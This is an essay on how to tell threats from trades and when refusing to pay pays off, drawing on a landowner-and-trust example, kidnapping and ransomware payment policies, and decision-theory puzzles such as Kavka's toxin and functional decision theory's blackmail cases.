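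Legal punishment is also a hard case. A state that could not announce penalties might still lock up dangerous people, but it would have little reason to collect fines that exist only to deter. Much of criminal law would therefore count as contrived threats. Elhauge sets such cases aside because a government that may lawfully compel an act does not need anyone's agreement.

Grant Lamond's account of coercion depends on intention instead of prediction. On this account, the wrong in a coercive threat is proposing to do something *because* the recipient doesn't want it. The landowner with no buyer fits, since it would leave the trees alone if the trust didn't care about them. So does a state that chooses prison because criminals dislike it. Elhauge's test doesn't require establishing a motive, although the lack of any other reason to act is good evidence that a threat is contrived.

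### What the payoffs leave out

For a program, it would be convenient to have a definition that used only the payoffs. In the running example, four conditions together make a demand extortion:

- Payment is the best outcome for the threatener (10, against 0 or −20).
- Payment leaves the target worse off than the default, in which nobody makes a threat (−10, against 0).
- Carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than dropping it, and worse off than the default (−20, against 0).
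- Carrying out the threat leaves the target worse off than the default (−100, against 0).

The fourth condition separates extortion from ordinary bargaining, where a seller who walks away leaves the buyer where she started. The landlord fails to meet the third condition if a new tenant would pay. The state may meet all four if prisons cost more than they return and the default is a world without enforcement. A boycott that forces a company to treat its workers fairly may also meet all four, because none of the conditions depends on who is in the right.

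All four conditions depend on the default, but it can't be inferred from the payoffs that remain once a demand has arrived. Nesov raises this problem in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*. Suppose a surgeon offers a patient an operation. If he pays for it, he ends at −10 and she earns 10. If he doesn't, he ends at −100 and she loses 20 on an operating theatre she has already hired. The trust and a committed landowner face exactly these payoffs after the letter arrives. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise observes that extortion has the payoff structure of bargaining over gains from trade.

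The two situations differ only in what would have happened if the other party had never appeared. The patient would have been at −100 and the trust at 0. But that outcome is no longer possible by the time either of them has to choose, and Nesov asks why it should affect the choice. Without an answer, leaving a person's car undamaged looks like "a charitable gift". Nesov suspects that "blackmail" may just be the name people give to a feeling that they should not cooperate, produced by mental processes they don't understand. In that case, people told to ignore blackmail must recognize it mostly by intuition, which doesn't help someone writing a program.

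People also disagree in good faith about what the default is. In 1962 the Americans took it to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought a country could by default station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Each side could therefore describe the other as the one making threats.

### Whether it helps to be known as a payer

One answer to Nesov is that the default matters because the target's policy can affect whether the default happens. A commenter on the essay points out that someone who had convincingly committed to refusing blackmail would not have received the demand. The commenter wants a threatener to choose somebody else but wants a trader to "pick me".

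A test based on policies therefore counts a demand as extortion if the target is worse off when others expect it to comply, and as a trade if the target is better off. For example, a couple known to pay for photographs give photographers a reason to wait outside hotels, while a tenant known to pay rent finds it easier to get a flat. Boulders roll whether or not drivers swerve, so a driver can get out of the way without considering reputation.

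Criminal law is easier to handle if the test covers everyone who lives under the law. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests asking whether the average agent is better off with a practice than in a world without it. Its example is a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. For a complete egoist, who would by default walk past, this is technically extortion. But anyone might need help one day, so the average person has reason to support the law.

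The table gives the results for all five cases, assuming that the photographer has no other use for the pictures.

| Case | Predictive baseline | Moral baseline | Contrived-threat test | Payoff conditions | Policy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Threat | Not a threat, if he may publish | Threat | Threat, if publishing costs him anything | Threat |
| Eviction for unpaid rent | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat, if he can relet | Not a threat |
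| Walking away from a sale | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat at the market price | Not a threat | Not a threat at a reasonable price |
| Legal punishment | Not a threat, if routine | Not a threat, if the law is just | Threat, if it serves only to deter | Threat, if it costs the state more than it returns | Not a threat, for the average person |
| Boulder | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat |

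The policy test comes closest to what most people would want, and it explains why the other tests work when they do. But its results depend on which policies one compares. A buyer known to pay any price will attract sellers who charge very high prices. She is better off than if she never bought anything, but worse off than if sellers knew she would pay only a reasonable amount. The test also requires a forecast of how other people would respond to a reputation, which may be harder than judging one letter. And it comes close to defining a threat as whatever an agent should refuse. The rule "refuse threats" then doesn't help the agent until it has worked out what would follow from being known to comply.

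### Threateners that come to want the harm

Several of these tests depend on what the other party wants, and a threatener may be able to change its own wants. Suppose the landowner comes to like felling, so that its payoff from clearing the wood is now 5 instead of -20. The third payoff condition no longer holds. Anyone would also predict the felling, and the landowner can truthfully say that it would fell the wood even if it could not write to the trust.

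A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* proposes asking what the other party would do if it did not think the target could respond to incentives. Suppose someone demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child from a pond. If he would have saved the child anyway, this is blackmail. If the demand comes from Clippy, an imaginary machine that cares only about paperclips, it is a trade, because Clippy would otherwise have let the child drown. (Another commenter objects that an agent unable to respond to incentives isn't well defined, so it is unclear what the other party should imagine.)

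The first commenter saw that this test gives others a reason to become sadistic so that their threats look like offers. The proposed remedy applies the same question to the change of preferences. If they became sadistic only because they expected the target to respond, the demand is still blackmail. On this view, the landowner's taste for felling counts only if the landowner would have acquired it without any prospect of payment.

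Elhauge describes the same manoeuvre in contract disputes. People may work themselves into a rage because anger makes their threats believable, or take on debts so that they have less to lose by breaking a contract. A court cannot easily tell contrived anger from ordinary anger, or measure whether it is strong enough to outweigh a financial loss. Contract law therefore generally requires an objective reason for the threatened act, which courts have interpreted as one outside the control of the party who wants new terms.

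Tracing a preference to its origin may lead to someone else. A contributor to the discussion of *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* considers an agent whose only goal is to make its target pay. Such an agent, the contributor argues, is either a minion that something else has sent or a feature of a hostile natural world. If somebody sent it, the target can ask whether they did so because they expected payment. If nobody did, it is more like the boulder. (Threateners that deliberately make themselves unresponsive, sometimes called "stones", raise the further problem of what to do when they have not been deterred.)

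Some people may always have wanted to do the harm. In Nesov's thread, one commenter imagines a man who enjoys blowing up cars and asks for $10,000 to leave one alone. The commenter calls this blackmail, even though the man would prefer the explosion. Under Elhauge's test it is a warning, and an owner with a valuable car might be better off paying. But once people learn that owners pay in such cases, others will pretend to enjoy blowing up cars.

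Transparency makes a threat easier to disguise. If the trust's deed allows payment only to landowners with a written offer for their timber, a landowner who reads the deed can ask a friendly sawmill for one. To catch this, the trust would need to know how the landowner got the offer, so the landowner would have to be somewhat transparent too.

### The cost of sorting wrongly

How an agent should respond to a demand depends on how likely it is to mistake a trade for a threat, or a threat for a trade, and on how much harm each mistake would do. An agent that treated every "or else" as a threat could not rent a flat or buy bread, but if it accepted every demand as a trade, it would pay anyone who asked.

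Let w be the probability that the landowner's letter is a genuine warning, and suppose that a landowner who is only threatening will drop the matter after a refusal. Refusing then loses the wood only if the letter is genuine, so the trust should refuse when w is below its critical risk, which was 10 per cent for a single payment and 50 per cent if paying would bring four more demands. Paying would bring those demands because others cannot tell which letters will lead the trust to pay. If the trust could reliably identify genuine warnings, and was known to do so, it would attract fewer false ones, so w would rise and paying would cost less. If some threateners are committed and will fell the wood after a refusal, refusing is riskier than this calculation assumes.

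Courts face the same choice, and Elhauge explains several legal rules as ways of favouring one mistake over the other. For many agreements made under pressure, the victim must show that the threatened act would have left her significantly worse off. This protects some genuine warnings that a court might mistake for threats, but it lets small threats through. Requiring an objective reason has the opposite effect. It stops people from faking anger, but it blocks agreements with people who really were angry enough to act.

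Blackmail laws lean further towards refusal. An investigative reporter who would publish a story anyway, but offers to drop it for money, is giving an uncontrived warning. Yet some criminal statutes prohibit the offer even when the public has little legitimate interest in the information. Elhauge suggests that an exception would let too many real blackmailers escape, because courts would often fail to distinguish them from such reporters. He finds an unwritten exception for lawsuits, which often end with one side paying the other to keep quiet. The parties have already gathered the information and usually dislike each other, so they might well have disclosed it even if they couldn't ask for money.

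## Refusal as a policy others can read

Once an agent can distinguish threats from other demands fairly well, it has to decide how to respond to the demands it judges to be threats. The simplest policy is to refuse them all, as the trust's founding deed requires.

Before writing to the trust, the landowner looks up how the trust would respond to a demand for 10. If the trust were a program, the landowner could run it with the demand as input. The landowner finds that the trust would refuse, which would leave the landowner at −20 if it had bound itself to fell the wood and at 0 if it had not. It can get 0 by doing nothing, so it neither binds itself nor writes.

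The trust still cares just as much about trees. It would still pay 10 for a firebreak, or to stop a landowner with a real timber buyer from felling, whereas a trust that had protected itself by caring less would not. The landowner making the threat may know exactly how much the trust dreads the felling, but cannot exploit this, because a greater loss no longer makes the trust more likely to pay.

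All this assumes that the landowner reads the deed correctly and in time. It also assumes that threateners respond to what they read, and that a refuser still refuses if a threat arrives anyway. The last two assumptions are open to dispute, but accurate reading matters even if they hold.

### When the threatener misreads the target

A simple calculation with the running numbers, offered as an illustration and not a published result, shows roughly how accurate the reading has to be. Suppose the landowner has many woods, each valued by a different trust. Some trusts would pay and others would refuse. The landowner inspects each trust and misjudges it with probability e, whether it is a payer or a refuser. The landowner then makes a committed threat to every trust it judges to be a payer and leaves the others alone.

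A refuser receives a threat only if the landowner misreads it, and then loses 100, so refusing costs 100e on average. A payer receives a threat whenever the landowner reads it correctly, and then loses 10, so paying costs 10(1 − e). Refusing is the cheaper policy if

h × e < p × (1 − e), which rearranges to e < p / (p + h).

With h = 100, the threshold is 10/110, or 1/11. For a trust that cares a hundred times as much (h = 10,000), it is 10/10,010, or just under 0.1 per cent.

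| Chance of a misreading (e) | Average loss of a payer | Average loss of a refuser, h = 100 | Average loss of a refuser, h = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 10.0 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 1 | 100 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 5 | 500 |
| 20% | 8 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 5 | 50 | 5,000 |

An error rate of 1 per cent makes refusal an excellent policy for the first trust but a terrible one for the second. The more an agent cares, the more accurately others must read it for refusal to be worthwhile. A threatener that can run the target's code might be wrong less than once in a thousand times, but one that relies on press statements and rumour would probably be wrong more often.

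The landowner also chooses p, the amount it demands. If it asks for 1 instead of 10, the threshold for a trust with h = 100 falls from 1/11 to 1/101, because paying costs the trust less. But small demands are risky for the landowner. To break even at p = 1 and c = 20, it needs 20 out of 21 threats to succeed, so it has to be very good at picking targets that will pay.

### Refusers that look like everyone else

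If the landowner cannot tell refusers from payers at all, a refuser receives as many threats as a payer and loses ten times as much from each.

Its refusals do help other trusts. Each refusal leaves the landowner with a loss of 20 instead of a gain of 10, so one more refuser among 1,000 trusts lowers the landowner's average return from a threat by 30/1,000, or 0.03. The refuser bears the whole extra loss of 90, while all the trusts share any benefit, as in the earlier example of the ten firms.

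If enough trusts refuse to pay, even a landowner that reads their policies fairly accurately will stop making threats. Suppose there are 11 payers and 55 refusers, and the landowner misreads one trust in 11. It threatens ten payers and five refusers, gains 100 from the payers, loses 100 on the refusers, and breaks even. At that error rate, if fewer than one trust in six would pay, the landowner loses money by threatening the trusts that look like payers. It therefore stops, and the remaining payers are safe even though they have refused nothing.

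### Payers that pose as refusers

A payer that poses as a refuser loses nothing if the landowner believes it, because the landowner then makes no threat. If the landowner sees through the pose, the payer hands over 10, as it would have anyway, whereas a real refuser would lose 100. So when posing costs nothing, it is never worse than paying openly, and every payer has a reason to do it.

Payers who imitate refusers hurt real refusers in two ways. The landowner learns to discount any signal that payers can imitate, so it mistakes refusers for payers more often. Payers who pass as refusers also lose less, which makes refusing less attractive by comparison. If half the payers pass as refusers, paying costs only 5 on average, and a trust with h = 100 does better by refusing only if the landowner mistakes refusers for payers less than 5 per cent of the time.

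A refuser therefore has to show something that a payer can't easily copy. A deed that nobody can amend is a good start, but a trust could have such a deed and also a rich patron who quietly settles with landowners. A landowner who knew about both would send demands to the patron instead. Source code raises the same difficulty, since the reader has to know that the published program, and nothing else, will handle the demand.

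Reputation makes an agent partly transparent, because outsiders can see its past actions but not how it decides. An agent that pays one time in five will refuse ten times in a row about 11 per cent of the time, so ten public refusals leave some doubt. A record also leaves out secret payments, and the people who built it may have left. Building a record means larger losses for an agent that cares a great deal, since it loses h each time it refuses a committed threat.

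### Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers

Several governments have spent decades trying to build a reputation for refusing kidnappers' demands. Kidnapping differs from the landowner game because the harm begins before the demand, so a policy of refusal has to deter the kidnapping itself. The people who set the policy are also not the ones who suffer when it fails.

In a RAND Corporation review, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) traces the American policy to a hostage crisis in Khartoum in March 1973. Members of Black September had seized diplomats and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who shot Robert Kennedy. President Nixon told a press conference that the government could not and would not give in to blackmail. The hostage-takers heard this on the news, and hours later they killed two Americans and a Belgian. Nixon's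 answer became general policy, but it came too late to deter these hostage-takers.

Jenkins argues that the policy might fail to deter later kidnappers because they may not know of it, may not believe it or may not care. He uses a database of 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. In 18, the kidnappers were remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally ill, who probably did not know American policy. In another 118, nobody knows who the kidnappers were, but most seem to have been criminals who wanted cash and did not care whether it came from a government, an employer or a family. American policy has never stopped employers and families from paying.

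Kidnappers also had reason to doubt that the United States would refuse concessions. In the 1980s, while official policy still ruled them out, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon. The kidnappers released some hostages as the arms arrived and took others to replace them. The scandal that followed made it widely known that the government had made concessions while claiming to refuse them.

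The best evidence in Jenkins's review that kidnappers notice who pays comes from Argentina in the 1970s. The government refused kidnappers' demands, so guerrillas turned from officials to company executives, whose employers paid. Ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Refusal seems to have protected the government partly by shifting the threats to companies. Brazil, which gave in, released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador kidnapped that December. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, which refused, and by the mid-1970s they had declined in all three countries. Jenkins attributes the decline mainly to the destruction of the kidnapping groups, often by brutal means.

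He makes a similar point about the United States, where families routinely paid ransoms to ordinary criminals but kidnapping stayed uncommon because the police usually caught the kidnappers. A target known to pay can still be safe if someone else makes the crime risky enough.

### What the kidnapping figures show

The main statistical evidence for refusal comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They modelled how often terrorists kidnapped people from three groups of countries, using a method that detects when the underlying rate changed. They estimated that negotiations in which kidnappers won concessions encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more in 1978–2013.

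The three groups were the United States and the United Kingdom; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay ransoms. Jenkins reports how often cases ended in some kind of concession.

| Nationality of hostages | Cases with a concession, 1978–2000 | Cases with a concession, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
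| European Union without the United Kingdom | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The difference between countries that refuse to pay kidnappers and countries that pay is smaller than their reputations suggest. After 2000, kidnappers got something in about one in ten cases involving Americans, and in fewer than one in four involving citizens of countries said to pay. By the break-even formula, a kidnapper who gained five times as much from a success as he lost from a failure would need to succeed one time in six, so he would avoid Americans and take citizens of a country said to pay, such as Italy. A kidnapper who gained ten times as much as he lost would need to succeed only one time in eleven, and could expect to profit from taking either.

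According to Brandt and colleagues, the median rate of kidnapping rose by 80 per cent for the European Union group after 2006 and by 72 per cent for the ten countries after 2008. These results are not independent, since eight of the ten countries belong to the European Union. They calculate that the United States and the United Kingdom avoided an increase of 87 per cent by refusing. This is an estimate of what would have happened under another policy, and kidnappings of Americans did not actually fall. Jenkins also mentions a rival explanation for part of the European increase. Al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in those years in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons.

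*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from the American think tank New America, reaches a different conclusion. New America used public sources to compile a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French people and 137 Britons. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens in the database, and it attributes most kidnappings to general instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. A West Point study by Loertscher and Milton (2015), which Jenkins also reviews, likewise found little sign that jihadist groups chose victims by nationality, and many victims seem to have been taken because they happened to be nearby.

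These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies made different comparisons. Brandt and colleagues asked whether kidnappings of a group's citizens increased after concessions. New America compared totals between countries, without knowing how many citizens of each country were within reach of kidnappers. If twice as many Americans as French people were working in dangerous places, 225 American hostages against 143 French ones would mean a lower risk for each American. Nobody has good figures for how many people from each country were working in such places. But if kidnappers mostly take whoever is at hand, as Loertscher and Milton believe, they do not choose targets by their government's policy, and a policy of refusal can reduce kidnappings only by making kidnapping less profitable overall.

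The studies agree much more closely about what happens to hostages. New America found that 81 per cent of jihadist groups' hostages from the European Union (excluding Britons) were freed, but only 33 per cent of Britons and 25 per cent of Americans. The Islamic State (ISIS) held four Americans in Syria, none of whom survived, and 16 continental Europeans, 14 of whom came home. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of their other Western hostages.

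Combining the death rates with the estimates most favourable to refusal suggests that refusal nearly halves the number of Americans jihadists kidnap but doubles the number who die. On those estimates, for every 100 Americans jihadists kidnap under the present policy, they would have kidnapped 187 if the government had made concessions. At the American death rate, 47 of the 100 die. At the rate for other Westerners, about 22 of the 187 would have died.

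That comparison is rough and probably understates the case for refusal. Jihadists were especially hostile to the United States, so they might have killed many of these hostages whatever its policy, though Loertscher and Milton note that jihadists regard France with similar hostility but release far more of its citizens. The comparison also leaves out anyone killed with weapons that ransoms would have bought. Still, it has the same form as the misreading threshold. Refusal prevents some threats and makes the others much worse, so if h is large, refusal has to prevent nearly all of them to be the better policy.

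In 2010, after a failed attempt to rescue an aid worker in Niger, French President Sarkozy resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 deaths of French hostages in New America's database came after that attempt, some of them during raids or in reprisal for them. But France did not stop paying ransoms, and it paid ISIS in 2014. Kidnappers therefore had little reason to treat the new policy as a firm refusal, so it harmed some French hostages without much prospect of deterring kidnappings.

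### Freezing families' assets in Italy

Italy tried to make ransom payments impossible rather than rely on families to refuse. A law of March 1991 provided for freezing the assets of a kidnap victim and the victim's close family. In principle, kidnappers can easily read this kind of refusal, because they can look up the law and do not have to guess whether a desperate parent will hold out.

*Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021), an article on the Calabrian mafia, combines police records with other accounts to cover 688 ransom kidnappings in Italy between 1968 and 2012. Of these, 511 took place in 1974–84, about 46 a year, and 102 in 1985–94, about ten a year. After that the crime largely disappeared. Most of the decline therefore came before the law, and Barbieri and Mete conclude that the law was "not a watershed moment" and explains little by itself.

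A simple before-and-after comparison of the asset freeze could pick up the effects of other changes at about the same time. Kidnapping had become a political embarrassment for a weak government, the police were better organised and equipped, and the drug trade offered mafia groups safer profits. At Luino, in the north, armed officers killed all four members of a gang before it could carry out a planned kidnapping. Penalties changed too. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, studied Italian kidnappings between 1960 and 2012 and found that hostage deaths became more common when the penalty for kidnapping rose, since killing the hostage then added less to the kidnapper's sentence. The trend reversed once the penalty for murder rose as well.

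The law may also have done little to stop payments. Barbieri and Mete think that ransoms very probably continued after 1991, some paid with covert state money passed through intermediaries. Families felt betrayed when a magistrate froze their accounts, and they looked for other ways to pay. Kidnappers who knew this had no reason to believe that the law would prevent payment.

Paying did not always end a kidnapping. Kidnappers seized Cesare Casella, a young man from Pavia, in January 1988. His family paid a billion lire that August, but the kidnappers called it a first instalment and asked for more. The magistrate on the case froze the relatives' accounts, which he could already do at his discretion. Casella escaped after 743 days. A target who may face further demands after paying p has more reason to refuse than the numbers in the running example suggest.

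The encyclopedia chapter *Ransom Kidnapping* (2019) is more positive about such laws. It states that limiting a family's ability to pay makes the crime less frequent, though it warns of possible effects on deaths and on how long hostages are held. Barbieri and Mete's figures don't show clearly whether the law changed the length of captivity. The average kidnapping lasted 49 days in the 1970s, 99 in the 1980s, the decade before the law, and 74 in the 1990s. But they also found that kidnappings grew longer while the law was being prepared and coming into force, perhaps because both sides were testing each other's resolve.

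### Banning ransomware payments

The newest attempts at public refusal concern ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals an organisation's data so that criminals can demand money to return it or keep it secret. On 3 December 2026 the British government confirmed that it would ban hospitals, schools, councils and other public bodies from paying ransoms, along with operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) explains that criminals will have less reason to attempt attacks that cannot earn them anything. The ban is not yet law, so it has no results yet.

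The government set out its reasoning in the Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025). Criminals decide whether to invest in an attack partly by how likely they think the victim is to pay, so the Home Office wants the country to have "a reputation that the UK does not pay". It expects attacks to fall "eventually", a prediction based on criminals' incentives rather than on measured results.

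The assessment also cites industry research from 2023, which found that, excluding the ransom itself, organisations that paid lost an average of $5.06 million and those that did not pay lost $5.17 million. If the two groups were otherwise alike, refusing would add only about $110,000 to the loss, and paying any larger ransom would cost more than refusing, even after the attack. With h below p, the misreading threshold is above one half, so a refuser would hardly need to be readable. But the groups may differ, since victims with good backups presumably refuse more often. For a hospital that can't treat patients, h may be far larger than the average suggests.

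Attackers would also have to know who is under the ban. MacColl (2025), in *Assess UK Ransomware Policy*, reports on a workshop that the defence think tank RUSI held in February 2025 with 38 participants, most of them from industry. They doubted that the ban would deter attacks, because most ransomware groups break in wherever they can and find out afterwards whom they have caught. One participant added that even a group that did choose its targets would be unlikely to know how Britain defines critical infrastructure. (Many of those present worked for companies that the ban would affect, or for firms that advise victims, so they were not neutral.)

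The UK's final plan for banning ransomware payments makes it harder for attackers to recognise some of the organisations it is meant to protect. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that the government will tell infrastructure operators that they are covered but, for security reasons, will not publish a full list. A spokesperson did not respond when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim may pay. Attackers can recognise a hospital or a school without a list, but they may not recognise a private company that supplies part of the power grid. That company may then suffer all the losses from refusing and get little of the protection. Without a public list, a company outside the ban can also claim to be covered, and the attacker cannot check.

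Some organisations may comply on paper and pay in secret. Participants in MacColl's workshop expected some large infrastructure companies to send payments through foreign offices or subsidiaries. They also worried about attacks that put lives at risk. A government that allowed no exceptions might let people die, but if it did allow them, attackers would insist that their victims qualified. If an exception for danger to life were published, attackers would know which harm to threaten.

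It will be difficult to tell whether the ban works, because the number of reported attacks already varies widely without one. Ransomware incidents reported to Britain's data protection regulator rose from 132 in the last quarter of 2022 to 511 in the second quarter of 2023. The total for the first three quarters then fell by a third, from 895 in 2023 to 600 in 2024. The new law will also require medium and large organisations to report attacks within 72 hours, so recorded attacks could rise when the ban begins even if actual attacks fall. Britain probably accounts for less than a tenth of the world's ransomware victims, so the ban may have little effect on whether ransomware is profitable overall.

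By 2022 the American states of North Carolina and Florida had passed different bans on ransomware payments by public bodies, according to StateScoop's *Time will tell if states’ ransomware payment bans curb threat*. Florida's law covers state agencies, counties and municipalities, so it is fairly easy to tell who must refuse. In The Record's *An inside look into states’ efforts to ban gov’t ransomware payments*, a North Carolina official argues that the ban discourages attackers and also saves time in a crisis, because nobody has to debate whether to pay. The ban would save that time even if attackers hadn't heard of it.

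Since 30 September 2025, Ohio has allowed a local government to pay a ransomware demand only if its legislative body approves the payment in a formal resolution (*Ohio law to require local governments to formally approve ransomware payments*, 2025). Having to vote in public may make councillors less willing to pay. But if they approve a payment, other attackers can read the resolution and learn that this local government gives in. The law makes local governments more transparent without requiring them to refuse, which could leave those that pay worse off than if they had paid in secret.

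An organisation can also reduce the harm from refusing by keeping good backups. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) models how investment in backups affects an organisation's willingness to pay and the attackers' decisions, and its numerical results show that coordinated investment by many organisations can deter attackers. In the running example, a backup that cut h from 100 to 10 would raise the misreading threshold from 1/11 to 1/2. The organisation would then do better to refuse as long as attackers could tell refusers from payers better than chance. Backups do not help if the threat is to publish stolen data, however. In March 2024, for example, a ransomware group posted three terabytes of patient data from NHS Dumfries and Galloway.

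## Whether to keep refusing once the threat has been made

Backups make a refusal less painful, but a target may still face a threat that will hurt a great deal to refuse. Suppose the conservation trust has no founding deed, only trustees who have resolved never to pay. The landowner misreads them, commits itself to felling the wood if they refuse, and sends its letter. The trustees can now pay and end at −10 or refuse and end at −100. Refusing can't prevent this threat, because the landowner has already made it. Suppose also that nobody else will ever learn what they did, so refusing can't prevent later threats either.

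If the trustees would give in once threatened, a landowner who can predict this will threaten them. Their resolution therefore protects them only if they would keep it even after a threat, the one situation where keeping it does them no good. Philosophers have argued for nearly fifty years about whether a rational agent would keep such a resolution.

### Intentions that nobody wants to carry out

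Much of the debate grew out of nuclear deterrence. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagined a nation that could probably prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the postwar world. It would also kill many millions of civilians, set back the world's recovery and perhaps produce enough fallout to end the human race. The nation would therefore have excellent reasons to intend to retaliate, but conclusive reasons not to retaliate once attacked.

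Kavka called such cases Special Deterrent Situations. The trustees face a milder version, in which their own losses are at stake rather than the lives of innocent people. Intending to refuse would probably keep the landowner from making the threat, but actually refusing would cost the trustees 90 more than paying.

A common moral principle holds that if it would be wrong to do something in certain circumstances, it is also wrong to intend to do it if those circumstances arise. *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* (1989), a doctoral dissertation, discusses this as the wrongful intentions principle. Someone who accepts the principle can conclude that the nation should not even intend to retaliate. The philosopher David Gauthier drew the opposite conclusion, that retaliating would be right because intending to retaliate was right. Kavka rejected the principle and accepted that it can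 be right to intend what it would be wrong to do. David Lewis agreed, and in *Devil's Bargains* he also praised Kavka for separating the paradoxical cases from ordinary ones, in which a deterrent intention may be wrong simply because it is too risky or unlikely to work.

Kavka's position is hard to put into practice, because people who know they will have overwhelming reasons not to retaliate may be unable to intend to do so. He thought that rational and morally good leaders might first have to make themselves less rational or less good. The man in Parfit's robbery does something similar when he takes the drug.

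In 1983 Kavka turned this difficulty into a puzzle about a single person, which Somers (2010) quotes in *Kavka's toxin puzzle*. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. They would receive the money hours before they were due to drink, and could keep it without drinking.

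Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon they would have nothing to gain from drinking the toxin, and anyone who foresees this at midnight will expect not to drink it. Kavka concluded that people can't intend to do something just because having the intention would benefit them. They also need a reason to do it. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, used a mathematical model to look for the best course of action, but the course of action it produced was irrational, so a rational player could not use it.

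The toxin puzzle is harder than deterrence in one respect. Someone who wins the million must still decide that afternoon whether to drink the toxin, whereas a nation that deters an attack never has to decide whether to retaliate.

Gauthier answered that an agent should judge the act as part of the plan it belongs to. If adopting a plan is best for the agent, even allowing for the risk of having to carry out its unpleasant parts, then carrying them out is rational too. The natural reply is that once the attack has come, the plan has failed. Gauthier later accepted much of this. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), he proposed that an agent should continue with a plan only if it can still expect to do better than if it had never adopted it. By this test, a nation whose deterrent has failed need not retaliate, but someone who has won the million should still drink the toxin, because a million dollars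 and a day's illness are better than neither.

The trustees' resolution would fail the revised test as well, because without it they would have paid 10, and keeping it will now cost them 100. But if the landowner can foresee that they will drop the resolution when it sends a committed threat, the resolution won't deter the threat. The trustees need something closer to Gauthier's original view.

### A blackmailer who can predict the target

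Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an advanced AI research group, defend such a view in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). One of their test cases, Mechanical Blackmail, involves information that would incriminate both the blackmailer and the target. The blackmailer has written a program that will publish the information unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the target's response perfectly and starts the program only if she predicts payment. The target then receives a letter saying that the program is running.

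An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects. Because the program is already running, the agent would lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing, so it pays. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Once an EDT agent has the letter, learning that it had paid would indicate a loss of $1,000, and learning that it had refused would indicate a loss of $1,000,000, so it pays too. The blackmailer starts the program because she can follow both lines of reasoning. Before she started it, either agent would have paid for a binding arrangement that stopped it from giving in.

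Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if its choice sets the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. They compare an agent and an accurate prediction of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work, both will show 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, although neither affects the other. Anyone imagining a different sum should imagine it on both calculators. Likewise, when an FDT agent considers refusing to pay an accurate blackmailer, it imagines that the blackmailer predicted the refusal.

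The FDT agent therefore compares two possibilities, even after receiving the letter. If its procedure is to pay when it gets such letters, the blackmailer foresees this, starts the program and collects $1,000. If its procedure is to refuse, she foresees that and never starts the program. The agent refuses because losing nothing is better than losing $1,000.

A perfect predictor would never send this agent a letter. Suppose, though, that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e. A payer always receives the letter, so the average losses are:

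- for a policy of paying, $1,000;
- for a policy of refusing, e × $1,000,000.

If e is 0.09 per cent, refusing costs $900 on average, and the FDT agent refuses. It does so even though it has already received the letter, knows the blackmailer has made a mistake, and is about to lose a million dollars. If e is 0.11 per cent, refusing costs $1,100 on average, and the agent pays. The break-even point of 0.1 per cent is the same as the misreading threshold for a threatener who never overlooks a payer. FDT therefore does not recommend refusing every threat, because its recommendation depends on how accurately others can read the agent.

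### Paying for good news

In a second case, XOR Blackmail, the CDT agent joins the FDT agent in refusing. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and writes her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor explains that it sent the letter only because exactly one of two statements is true (a relation logicians call XOR): the house has termites, or she will pay.

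The letter contains no threat, since the predictor has no influence over the termites. But an EDT agent would still pay, because paying is much better news. Given that the letter has arrived and is honest, paying means there are no termites and the loss is $1,000, while refusing means there are termites and the loss is $1,000,000.

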